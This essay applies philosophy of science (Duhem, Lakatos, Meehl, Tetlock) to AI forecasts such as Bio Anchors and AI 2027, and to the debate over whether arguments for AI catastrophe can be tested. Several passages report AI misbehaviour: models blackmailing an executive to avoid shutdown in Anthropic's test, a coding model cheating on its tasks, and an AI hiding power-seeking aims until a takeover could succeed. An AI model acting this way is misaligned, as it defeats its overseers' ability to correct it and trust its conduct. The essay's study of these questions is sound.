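When a dated prediction fails, its author can say that the mechanism was right and only the timing was wrong. A bet made in 1980 shows why this is hard to judge. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had been warning that population growth would exhaust the world's resources, accepted a challenge from the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich and two colleagues made an imaginary purchase of $200 worth each of five metals: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the inflation-adjusted total was higher in 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, Ehrlich's side would. The world's population grew by about 800 million in those ten years, but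 the real prices of all five metals fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Ehrlich couldn't attribute this to timing alone, because he and Simon also disagreed about the mechanism. Ehrlich expected a growing population to compete for a limited stock of metal. Simon thought that any shortage would raise prices, giving people a reason to find new deposits, use less metal or switch to other materials. In Mill's terms, Simon had named the opposing cause in advance and predicted that it would outweigh Ehrlich's tendency.

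The result was still weak evidence for Simon's view of the long run, because the bet covered only five prices over one decade. A recession in the early 1980s reduced demand for metals, and an international scheme that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. The economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski later reran the bet over other decades and found that Ehrlich would have won in most of them.

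In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 new bets, on measures such as global temperature and cropland per person. Simon refused because he had predicted that people's lives would improve, and those measures could all get worse without making people worse off. An intermediate measure can test a prediction only if both sides agree on how it is connected to the outcome.

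### A mechanism that gave late dates

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, published a model known as "Bio Anchors" that derived dates for powerful AI from an explicit mechanism. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, using comparisons such as the computation done by a human brain or by all animals over the course of evolution. Cotra then estimated how quickly developers' "effective compute" would grow, which is the amount of computation they can afford, adjusted for how efficiently their algorithms use it. The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the amount needed for training. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

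Those dates now look late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in 2026, finds that Cotra was about right on how fast spending would grow and computation would get cheaper, but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual rate was about 200%.

The 30% came mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 system had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built yet. Later research showed that efficiency improves much faster on difficult frontier tasks than on easy ones like matching the 2012 system.

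A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. Suppose the target is twelve orders of magnitude above the 2020 level, roughly the distance Astral Codex Ten mentions. Suppose also that every year spending grows 1.4-fold and the computation a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold.

| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | 2.4-fold | 32 | 2052 |
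| Algorithms improve 1.7-fold, as in the image study | 3.1-fold | 24 | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold | 5.5-fold | 16 | 2036 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold and computation grows 3.6-fold | 11-fold | 12 | 2032 |

The last row uses growth rates measured by the research group Epoch AI. John Crox put Epoch's figures into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model and got a median date of 2030.

This is a better excuse than most claims that "the timing was off", because the model had separate parts and critics could find the faulty one and replace it with a measurement. Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history because nobody can predict what people will discover, but Cotra only had to predict how quickly discoveries in general would reduce costs. That is a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense, and Cotra got it wrong by measuring the pattern on an unrepresentative task.

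*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is much harsher. The critic points out that tiny worms called nematodes account for over 90% of the computation in the evolution estimate, and doubts that they have anything to do with how much computation AI needs. Astral Codex Ten replies that the highest and lowest estimates cancel out, so removing them barely changes the date. The critic answers that a method which produces absurd estimates at both ends shouldn't be trusted in the middle either.

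The arithmetic partly supports Astral Codex Ten. If computation grows 11-fold a year, a target that is wrong by a factor of 100 moves the date by only about two years, compared with more than five at 2.4-fold. But if computation isn't the main thing AI lacks, no estimate of the target will help. Nobody has yet tested the model's assumption that it is. The match between the model's 2030 date and what many people expected in early 2026 adds little support, since they were looking at the same trends.

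Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's model when it came out. He expected AI sooner, partly because researchers would look for a new approach if the existing one was going to take until the 2050s. He looks closer than Cotra on the date. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra did better on the path, because progress has mostly come from scaling up the existing approach and has followed measurable trends. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* disputes this. It counts having models work longer on each answer, which became important around 2024, as the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. If Astral Codex Ten is right, anyone who judged the two only by their dates would choose the worse account of how AI was advancing.

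The model's faults went beyond a wrong parameter value. Cotra acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model. But as the researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out, the model treated it as a fixed number instead of a range, which made very early dates look less likely than they should have.

### Forecasting the path

Yudkowsky and Soares think the path is harder to predict than the outcome, but Daniel Kokotajlo has predicted it with some success. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story in which each year is a plausible continuation of the last. Collier (2026) went through the story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

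Kokotajlo foresaw that chatbots would lead to models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then to groups of AI agents that check one another's work. He expected AI assistants in 2026 and American restrictions on chips for China in 2024, but the restrictions came in 2022. He says he worked out the obvious next use of the technology at each stage and was partly lucky with the years.

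He also expected a flood of AI propaganda to split political groups into separate versions of the internet, which didn't happen. New chip factories took longer than he thought. He predicted that companies would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they trained them on problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* says the essay could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", which seems fair, though Alexander had by then written another scenario with Kokotajlo.

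In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe that scenario as their best guess and predictive accuracy as their goal. In it, AI automates coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. The table compares some of the scenario's numbers with what happened.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
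|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

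The last row comes from Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. The other rows come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, assessed its own work and concluded that the numbers had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

That figure depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and if each prediction counts equally, the average is 75% and the median 84%. A single pace also hides big differences, since revenue was ahead of schedule while the coding score rose only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points. Forecasters who can stretch the timetable after the fact can excuse any delay, but not events that never happen or happen in the wrong order.

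In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may have come from leaving older predictions, including the coding score, out of the new grading. According to the update, the chapter "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government brings its AI projects together, had not come true. The biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. As in the 2021 essay, several of the worst misses were about how governments and the public would react. These misses matter for arguments about catastrophe, because whether people would stop a dangerous AI in time depends on the same kind of reaction.

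Three months later the scenario no longer looked slow. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their mathematical model had given this less than a 4% chance. On this measure the scenario did better than the model built to improve on it, although METR's estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold.

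The group's dates became later during 2025. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November, all the authors expected AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed things down. The order of the stages stayed the same.

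None of this tests the scenario's account of an AI takeover, which comes after the part that can be graded. But it weakens a common reason for leaving out the path. If Kokotajlo could describe several years of AI development in advance, others who claim to understand the mechanism should be able to predict some of the steps too.

### What an undated claim still owes

Someone who predicts what a superintelligence would do doesn't have to predict when someone will build one, and Yudkowsky's youthful date for nanotechnology is a good reason to be wary of trying. But they should give some idea of how long the predicted outcome would take once a superintelligence exists. Ice melts within minutes in hot water, and the rules of chess don't let a game go on forever. Without a similar time limit, if people were still alive twenty years after someone built a superintelligence, a supporter of the thesis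 could say that the disaster was merely late.

A rough figure would be enough. Suppose one person thinks that, once a superintelligence exists, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving each year, and another thinks there is no danger. Five years of survival would favour the second person's view by 32 to 1, or five bits of evidence. If the first person had said the chance of survival would take fifty years to fall to 50%, the same five years would provide only a tenth of a bit. Someone who gives no figure can move from the one-year estimate to the fifty-year estimate without anyone noticing.

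The clock also needs to start at an event that people can recognise without knowing the outcome. Lifland and colleagues use the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI researchers, even if the humans were the best in the world. A proponent could choose a more demanding event, but should not define superintelligence so that human survival proves the AI wasn't superintelligent. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" would then be true by definition and give no warning about any actual machine.

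Until the claim's condition is met, only intermediate signs can test it. The AI Futures Project tracks company revenue, how much AI speeds up programming and the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. These measures help to show how soon the condition may be met, but they provide little evidence about what would follow, because someone who thinks superintelligence would be harmless could predict exactly the same numbers.

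Signs of danger have to come from the later steps of the argument. They don't need dates either, since a theorist can predict the order of events instead. For example, someone might predict that developers will lose the ability to correct their systems' goals before those systems can do all AI research unaided. That prediction would fail, whatever the year, if AI took over the research while developers could still correct its goals reliably. A theorist can also predict that control will fail suddenly, with no earlier sign, but then the years before the failure can't provide evidence for the claim.

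## Advance predictions and explanations made afterwards

When a prediction fails, its author can almost always keep the theory by blaming something else, because few theories predict anything on their own. To predict where a planet will be next month, an astronomer needs the law of gravity, but must also assume that they know which other bodies are pulling on the planet and that their telescope works. Philosophers call these extra premises **auxiliary assumptions**. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a failed prediction shows only that at least one of the premises is false, not which one.

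Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. In the 1840s Uranus was drifting from the path Newton's law implied. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the law and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of where Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Le Verrier later tried to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan close to the Sun, but nobody ever found it. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity, so this time the error was in Newton's law itself.

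### Which repairs count as progress

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought scientists were right to protect a promising theory from its first failures. He described a research programme as a "hard core" of claims that its supporters won't give up, surrounded by auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. He called a programme progressive if these adjustments lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only account for failures that are already known.

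The Neptune repair was progressive because astronomers could use it to work out where to point their telescopes. Proposing Vulcan was a reasonable attempt too, but if its supporters had responded to the failed searches by saying that Vulcan was invisible, their programme would have been degenerating. Lakatos's test is a way to assess how a theory is doing, but he set no deadline for abandoning one, since a degenerating programme can recover.

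The psychologist Paul Meehl wanted theories to earn this protection by making risky predictions, meaning ones that would probably fail if the theory were false. A theory of climate that correctly predicts rain some time next April should impress nobody, he argued, but one that correctly predicts which seven days in April will be wet deserves to be taken seriously. There are about two million ways to choose seven days out of thirty, so the second success provides about 21 bits of evidence for the theory over a rival forecaster who knew only that seven days would be wet. The prediction that some AI systems will misbehave is much more like predicting rain some time in April.

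In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock studied what experts said after their confident political forecasts failed. He found seven common defences, and experts used them far more after failures than after successes. Any of these defences can be true, so the table also lists the kind of evidence that would support each.

| Defence | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The forecast's conditions were never met | The forecaster stated those conditions beforehand |
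| An outside shock interfered | The forecast held in places the shock didn't reach |
| It almost happened | The margin was small by a measure chosen beforehand |
| Only the timing was off | The earlier steps are happening in the predicted order |
| The subject is too unpredictable | The forecaster's original probabilities were modest |
| Exaggerating was the safer mistake | The forecaster had said beforehand that a missed danger would cost more than a false alarm |
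| Something improbable happened | The forecaster's other probabilities were well calibrated |

Someone who predicted that Quebec would vote to leave Canada in 1995 could fairly say that it almost happened, since the vote was 50.6% to 49.4% against. The sixth defence is different because it can justify issuing a warning without justifying belief in it.

### If one result supports a theory, the opposite result counts against it

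Probability theory puts a simple limit on these defences. For a theory $T$ and a possible piece of evidence $E$,

$$P(T) = P(E)\,P(T \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(T \mid \text{not } E).$$

A person's present belief has to equal the weighted average of the beliefs she might hold later, as with Alice's estimates of catastrophe. So if seeing AI misbehave would raise her confidence in a theory, not seeing it must lower her confidence.

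The two changes needn't be the same size. Suppose she gives the theory a 50% chance of being true. The theory implies a 90% chance that testers will catch an AI misbehaving this year, and its rival implies 60%. If they catch one, her belief should rise to 60%. If they don't, it should fall to 20%.

### Is the case for doom unfalsifiable?

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain every new fact after it appears and never make clear predictions beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from six kinds of misbehaviour in current AI, including Anthropic's Claude attempting blackmail in a test, a coding model regularly cheating on its tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They think this misbehaviour fits a theory that AI has "alien drives" much better than a theory that making AI nice is easy. But they also say friendly behaviour shows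 little about what an AI wants, because developers trained it to seem friendly.

One bad conversation can be much stronger evidence than one good conversation. Suppose the alien-drives theory implies misbehaviour in 1% of conversations and its rival implies 0.1%. One bad conversation then favours alien drives by 10 to 1, while one good conversation favours the rival by only 1.009 to 1. But if the conversations are independent, one bad conversation and 999 good ones together favour the rival by about 840 to 1. A list of bad cases therefore isn't much use without a count of the good ones.

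Real conversations aren't independent, though. If an AI behaves well because it has learned that people are watching, a thousand good conversations may all have that one cause, which makes them much weaker evidence than the calculation implies. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably make this point, but then they need to say what evidence of good behaviour they would accept.

Barnett and colleagues' essay has a similar problem. It calls the theory unfalsifiable, but also says the theory "would most naturally predict" that AI would plot to kill everyone, which people rarely, if ever, catch it doing. If the theory predicts such plots, it is testable and has done badly. If it predicts nothing about current AI, the absence of plots is no evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues could consistently argue that the theory once predicted plots and that its supporters later retreated to an untestable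 version, but they would need an earlier text predicting that AI as weak as today's would plot.

*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a passage-by-passage reply by forum user S.K., argues that current AIs don't plot takeovers because none could take over or survive without people, so they would gain nothing by trying. This is a sensible auxiliary assumption, because even an AI that wants power should attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is high enough. But if supporters of the risk argument would treat a real plot by today's AI as strong confirmation, they have to accept the absence of one as at least slight evidence against the argument. Adding the assumption would be progressive in Lakatos's sense if supporters also predicted that attempts will become more common as AI systems come to think they could succeed, and said roughly how much more common.

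Barnett and colleagues instead explain the six kinds of misbehaviour by saying that AI has *human* drives. Hitler was a person, and people also cheat and blackmail. But people are also kind and honest, so nearly anything an AI does could fit this theory. S.K. looks for a counterexample in a spiral-obsessed persona that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed, which got users to post its messages on Reddit. But people have odd obsessions too. Unless the two sides agree beforehand on what would count as alien, each can claim almost any case of misbehaviour as evidence for its theory.

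The triggers of AI misbehaviour may be a better test of whether AI has human or alien drives than the form the misbehaviour takes. An AI with human drives should lie mostly in situations that tempt people to lie, while some of the triggers for an AI with alien drives should make no sense to people. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that AI acts strangely when given odd text designed to make it misbehave. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect an adversary to choose a superintelligence's surroundings. S.K. answers that Grok's outburst didn't need an attack, because an employee had apparently only told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

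S.K. also argues that even if AI has human drives, making it safe could be no easier than preventing Germans from embracing Nazism. Another reader, commenting on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay on a forum for effective altruists, says that anyone who argues this way has left Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for a different one. That seems right, because alien goals are part of the hard core of their case, and evidence that AI could be dangerous in the way people are doesn't support that part. Readers on the forum also argued about motives, since Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run a company whose goal is to automate all valuable work, while MIRI's staff earn their living by warning about AI. These motives may matter when deciding whom to trust, but they don't change what either theory predicts.

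Whether evidence can count against a theory also depends on what the rival theory predicts. If an optimist and a pessimist expect the same events until someone builds a superintelligence, the optimist's theory is as untested as the pessimist's. Calling one of them unfalsifiable doesn't show which is more plausible.

### Ngo asks for a successful prediction

In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on this point in a series of written conversations. The transcript begins with Yudkowsky's older claim about self-improving AI. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had relied on it too heavily, because deep learning had since produced powerful AI without self-improvement. Yudkowsky replied that his argument could still be correct about self-improving AI, and that a more boring route to powerful AI had come first. He considered applying a correct argument to the wrong subject a very different mistake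 from reasoning badly about the right one.

Ngo answered that the old argument had an unstated premise, that nothing else would make it much less relevant, and that with this premise included, the argument was wrong. Yudkowsky agreed, and said people should learn to state such premises explicitly. This is the kind of auxiliary assumption that Duhem described. An argument about superintelligence needs a similar one, because even if capable agents tend to pursue outcomes, something else about how people build AI might matter more.

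Ngo then asked what had been successfully predicted using expected utility theory, which Yudkowsky uses to support his view that capable AI will pursue outcomes. Yudkowsky first cited the Apollo programme. He argued that evolution had selected people for life on the savanna, yet they went to the moon, so the ability to plan towards outcomes extends far beyond the conditions that produced it. Ngo said he wanted successful predictions, not evidence in general.

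Yudkowsky replied that expected utility theory had made few new predictions, because common sense had usually made the same ones already. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Critics call that too obvious to count, but without the theory there is no reason why people shouldn't have evolved to love rolling down hills instead. Similarly, expected utility theory predicts that if a new rule stops someone from making money in one way, she will look for another. Ngo thought that any theory could fit facts like these.

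Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how much a theory gains from explaining what people already know. Ngo said that people very easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits existing data, and that making falsifiable predictions is almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky said the only two major examples of general optimisation are natural selection and human beings, and that people can either reason carefully about those two or use some other theory without admitting it. Ngo replied that having so few examples made the lack of successful predictions more worrying.

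A calculation shows why Ngo worries about theories that fit known facts. Someone who guesses the results of ten coin tosses in advance has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. But someone who sees the results first and then searches through a thousand sets of random guesses has a 62% chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly. Philosophers call fitting a theory to a known result **accommodation**. It is weaker evidence than prediction when the theorist had many theories, or many versions of one theory, to choose from, but it can still be strong evidence when there was little to adjust. For example, Mercury's orbit had puzzled astronomers for decades before Einstein explained it, but his theory had no number he could adjust to get the right answer.

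Expected utility theory falls between these cases. Its mathematics is fixed, but after seeing what an agent does, people can choose which outcomes it is assumed to value, which makes the theory easy to fit to human behaviour.

Yudkowsky accepted that he should be less confident than he would be with a tested theory. He said that someone lost in a forest can guess which way is north, but shouldn't walk as confidently as someone with a map. Ngo also asked how likely it was that some unexpected development, which Yudkowsky called a miracle, would save humanity. Yudkowsky said less than 10%, partly because people seemed so unprepared to take advantage of one. The forest comparison justifies acting on a guess, but doesn't explain why he should be so confident in it.

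In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky counted OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who helped create it, because Amodei had made something like a prediction of its success in advance. By the same standard, Ngo was entitled to ask what Yudkowsky's theory had predicted.

Ngo also asked what Yudkowsky's view ruled out. Yudkowsky said he didn't think an AI could design a system that makes two strawberries, identical down to their cells, without the world ending. This prediction is quite specific, but AI could advance a great deal before anyone can test it. He also expected AI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars. Companies now sell driverless taxi rides in several cities, so this prediction has failed. But it depended on his view that regulation holds back most new technology, so its failure is much better evidence about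 the effects of regulation than about what a superintelligence would want.

### Wentworth's prediction about bacteria

In the discussion that followed, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave Ngo a prediction of the kind he had asked for. A bacterium needs several resources, such as energy and the building blocks of proteins, and can often turn one chemical into another by more than one route. Wentworth predicted that at any moment biologists could assign each chemical a value such that the bacterium suppresses every reaction that uses up more value than it produces.

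This rules out some behaviour. Suppose a bacterium can turn chemical A into chemical B using some energy, and can turn B back into A without using any. If $v$ is the value of each resource, the first reaction should run only if $v(B) \geq v(A) + v(\text{energy})$, and the second only if $v(A) \geq v(B)$. Both can hold only if energy is worth nothing. So a bacterium that needs energy shouldn't run both reactions at once, since that would only waste energy. The same reasoning applies to longer loops that would be much harder to spot. Wentworth hadn't seen any experiments on this, so he offered it as an advance prediction.

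Wentworth added that if the prediction failed, the bacterium was probably spending the resources on something useful that biologists hadn't understood yet. Another commenter objected that this meant no result could count against the theory. Wentworth replied that the explanation could be tested too. If biologists examined the exception and found no hidden use for the energy, that would be very strong evidence against expected utility theory.

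This answers most of the complaint. Brown fat cells, for instance, produce heat by burning fuel without storing the energy in the usual form. Animals do more of this when they are cold, so scientists can separately confirm that heat explains what looks like pure waste. The remaining weakness is that biologists can always look longer for a hidden use, so Wentworth would need to say how thorough a search has to be before its failure counts.

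Ngo called the example very useful. But even if it succeeded, it would mostly show that evolution makes bacteria efficient, and training an AI is a different process. Ngo doubted that the theory applied to AI as more than a suggestive metaphor. Yudkowsky answered that expected utility is a mathematical tool like arithmetic, not a theory of nature like Newton's, so it was a mistake to ask for a prediction like that of Neptune. He thought Ngo should instead ask how anyone knows that AI will resemble the mathematical picture. That is a better question, but it is about the world and mathematics alone can't settle it, so Yudkowsky still needs evidence of the kind Ngo wanted.

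### Did MIRI say that human values would be hard to specify?

The most detailed dispute of this kind began two years later. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) divides the task of giving an AI good goals into two problems. The first is to produce a function that people can inspect and use, and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. The second is to get an AI to care about that function. Barnett argues that MIRI used to think both problems were hard, and that the first has turned out to be easier than MIRI expected, because anyone can ask OpenAI's GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer. He concludes that MIRI should now think alignment is somewhat easier than it used to think.

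Barnett doesn't say that MIRI expected AI to be unable to understand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them, though many readers thought he did. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had always worried about getting human values into an AI's goals, not its beliefs. Bensinger added that people could already ask another person whether an outcome was good, and wondered what asking an AI would solve. Barnett thought it was much more valuable to have a computer that could make that judgment. He has a point, since a program can grade millions of outcomes during training and a person can't.

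The old texts can settle part of this question. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. If someone wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, the device might throw her out instead of carrying her to safety. Bensinger's essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* followed in 2013. Soares wrote a paper on value learning in 2016. In 2017 he gave a talk about Mickey Mouse, whose enchanted broom floods a room because he told it only to fill a cauldron. The table also includes MIRI's 2017 technical agenda and a page on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained ideas about alignment.

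| Text | In favour of Barnett's reading | In favour of MIRI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* | A safe wish would have to include all the judgements its maker would make | The device has no mind, so the story doesn't say an AI would fail to understand |
| Bensinger's essay | Programmers have to code the right goal, and don't fully understand human values themselves | A superintelligence could understand human values fully and still pursue the goal it started with |
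| Soares's paper | Safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task" | A machine that understands its designers' intentions won't necessarily act on them |
| Soares's talk | Much of the critical work is in learning the right objective | The AI's decisions also have to be properly connected to that objective |
| Technical agenda | Writing out people's full intentions is implausible even for simple tasks | Building an AI that can work out the intended goals isn't enough |
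| Arbital page | A function that gives the true value of any outcome would probably solve the whole problem, and nobody had a workable proposal | The function has to work on a complete physical description of the universe |

These texts show that MIRI expected a superintelligence to understand people, and that getting an AI to care wasn't the only difficulty MIRI wrote about. Bensinger comes close to granting the second point. He says that in 2014 MIRI used "value specification" for whatever remained after getting an AI to reliably maximise something simple, like the number of diamonds, and considered it a "smallish but nontrivial" part of alignment. So Barnett is right that MIRI saw a separate difficulty, but the texts don't show that it was the main one.

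MIRI was also surprised by how early AI learned to understand language. In 2010 someone told Yudkowsky that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and he called the remark "well said". Barnett suspects that MIRI expected AI to understand language only once its general abilities nearly matched people's, which would have been too late to help with alignment. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect abilities like GPT-4's so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI.

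How far GPT-4 solves the first problem depends on how good the function has to be. Barnett requires only the judgement of an ordinary person, and *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* supports him, because it describes the judgements its reader would make. The Arbital page sets a much higher standard. A function that wrongly approved one plan in a million would be excellent for everyday use, but an AI that searched a billion plans would find about a thousand that were wrongly approved. If one of those got the highest rating, the AI would choose it. GPT-4's good answers about ordinary cases don't show that its judgement would be reliable enough for such a search.

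Barnett says his function differs from mere understanding because an AI that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. But a function that consists of asking an AI is useful only if the AI answers honestly. People can check GPT-4's answers against their own judgement, but they couldn't always check a superintelligence's, so solving Barnett's first problem would then partly depend on solving his second.

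Even so, MIRI should have become somewhat more optimistic. If AI had kept misreading simple moral questions until it was close to superintelligence, MIRI could fairly have counted this as support for its warnings about specifying values, so the opposite result counts against them. The change may still be small. Suppose success requires both specifying values and getting an AI to care about them, and the chance of solving the first problem rises from 50% to 90%. If the chance of then solving the second is 5%, the overall chance of success rises from 2.5% to 4.5%; if it is 50%, the overall chance rises from 25% to 45%. Barnett and MIRI could therefore agree about what GPT-4 shows and still disagree about how much it improves the chance of success.

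A year later, Barnett said he had worded the post carelessly and restated his main idea. He thinks many people around 2015 expected a general AI to follow a slightly wrong goal to a disastrous extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users mean. The restated argument is about what AI does as well as what it knows, so the distinction between knowing and caring is a weaker reply to it. The argument's importance depends on whether a much more capable AI would still behave this way.

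One reviewer of the post said that someone who had just read Yudkowsky's early essays would know what they say better than someone who read them in 2008. The same applies to the people who wrote them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger may remember accurately what worried them most, but their readers could only respond to what they published.

### What to write down beforehand

A theorist could avoid much of this by separating the parts of a claim and saying which results would count for or against each one. For the dispute about human values, MIRI or its critics could have written something like this in 2015.

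| If AI that is weaker than a superintelligence... | "Values are hard to specify" | "It is hard to make AI care" |
|---|---|---|
| judges ordinary moral cases as people do | Much less likely | Hardly changes |
| still judges well when another AI searches for its mistakes | Less likely, even by the higher standard | Hardly changes |
| acts on good judgement when it expects no checks and could gain by cheating | Hardly changes | Less likely |
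| judges well but ignores its judgement in those conditions | Hardly changes | More likely |

The theorist and a critic should also each give rough probabilities for every result, so that they can replace any test on which their probabilities match before they spend years arguing about it. It is also worth recording which results would hardly change someone's view, because a person who says in advance that an AI's good answers won't reassure her can't fairly be accused of inventing an excuse when the AI gives them.

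The auxiliary assumptions need recording as well. Yudkowsky could have written in 2008 that his argument about self-improving AI assumed there was no easier route to powerful AI. A supporter of S.K.'s explanation could say now how capable an AI must be before the absence of takeover attempts counts against the theory. If an AI later reaches that level and makes no attempt, the supporter can still propose another explanation, but everyone will see that it is new.

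It also helps if a critic writes the summary and the theorist corrects it at the time. Yudkowsky did some of this in 2021, when he reviewed Ngo's summaries of their conversations and asked for many careful changes to phrases such as "will happen".

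## What today's AI systems can show about stronger ones

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think success with today's AI reveals much about a superintelligence. In a passage of their book that Barnett and colleagues quote, they describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop its developers from changing its goals, and "after", when an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Engineers can test their methods as much as they like, but only before the gap. The methods have to work after it "on the first try", because nobody could learn from the first failure of an AI that strong.

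Barnett and colleagues question whether there should be a sharp gap. Most technologies develop in steps, and an AI could be strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They give the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to spend time in this middle range, where developers can notice and correct problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

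Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar objection with a story about enslaved dragons. They think it hardly matters how slowly the dragons grow, because once all of them are mature they will "look at each other and nod" and roast their captors. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing slowly would make them safer.

Whether slow growth helps depends on how likely a dangerous AI is to reveal itself early. Suppose AI passes through five stages before it could win, and at each stage there is a 30% chance that a dangerous system tries something and visibly fails. If the stages are independent, the chance of getting through all five without a warning is $0.7^5$, or about 17%, compared with 70% for a single stage. But if the chance of a visible failure is only 2% per stage, the chance of no warning after five stages is still about 90%. In the dragon story,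 the chance of a visible failure is zero, so extra stages don't help. A warning is also useful only if developers respond by removing the problem rather than teaching the system to hide it.

### A change of policy for AI

The problem resembles the Lucas critique in economics, though neither side makes that comparison in these passages. Lucas argued that a relation between inflation and unemployment might hold only while people expected the old policy. Here, the relation is between how an AI behaves in tests and how it would behave if it could overpower people. An AI that wants power but expects to fail has a reason to behave well, and loses that reason once it expects to succeed. While it is weak, its record could be identical to that of an AI with harmless goals, in which case the record would provide no evidence about which of the two it is.

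The comparison with economics is imperfect. Economists already knew that workers and firms make plans, whereas people disagree about whether AI has lasting aims that it would hide. Also, the same workers live under the old and new policies, but a stronger AI is usually a newly trained system whose aims may be better or worse than its predecessor's.

Yudkowsky and Soares need evidence that training leaves unwanted aims in place and that an AI's behaviour depends on what it can get away with, because the possibility of a break is not enough on its own. Researchers can look for both kinds of evidence in AI that is too weak to be very dangerous.

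### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study called *Agentic Misalignment*. In its best-known scenario, researchers gave a model a goal, such as serving American interests, and access to a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. Explicit instructions not to do such things lowered the rate, but not to zero.

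This looks like Omohundro's argument that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues doubt that such results show much about what AI tends to do. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI.

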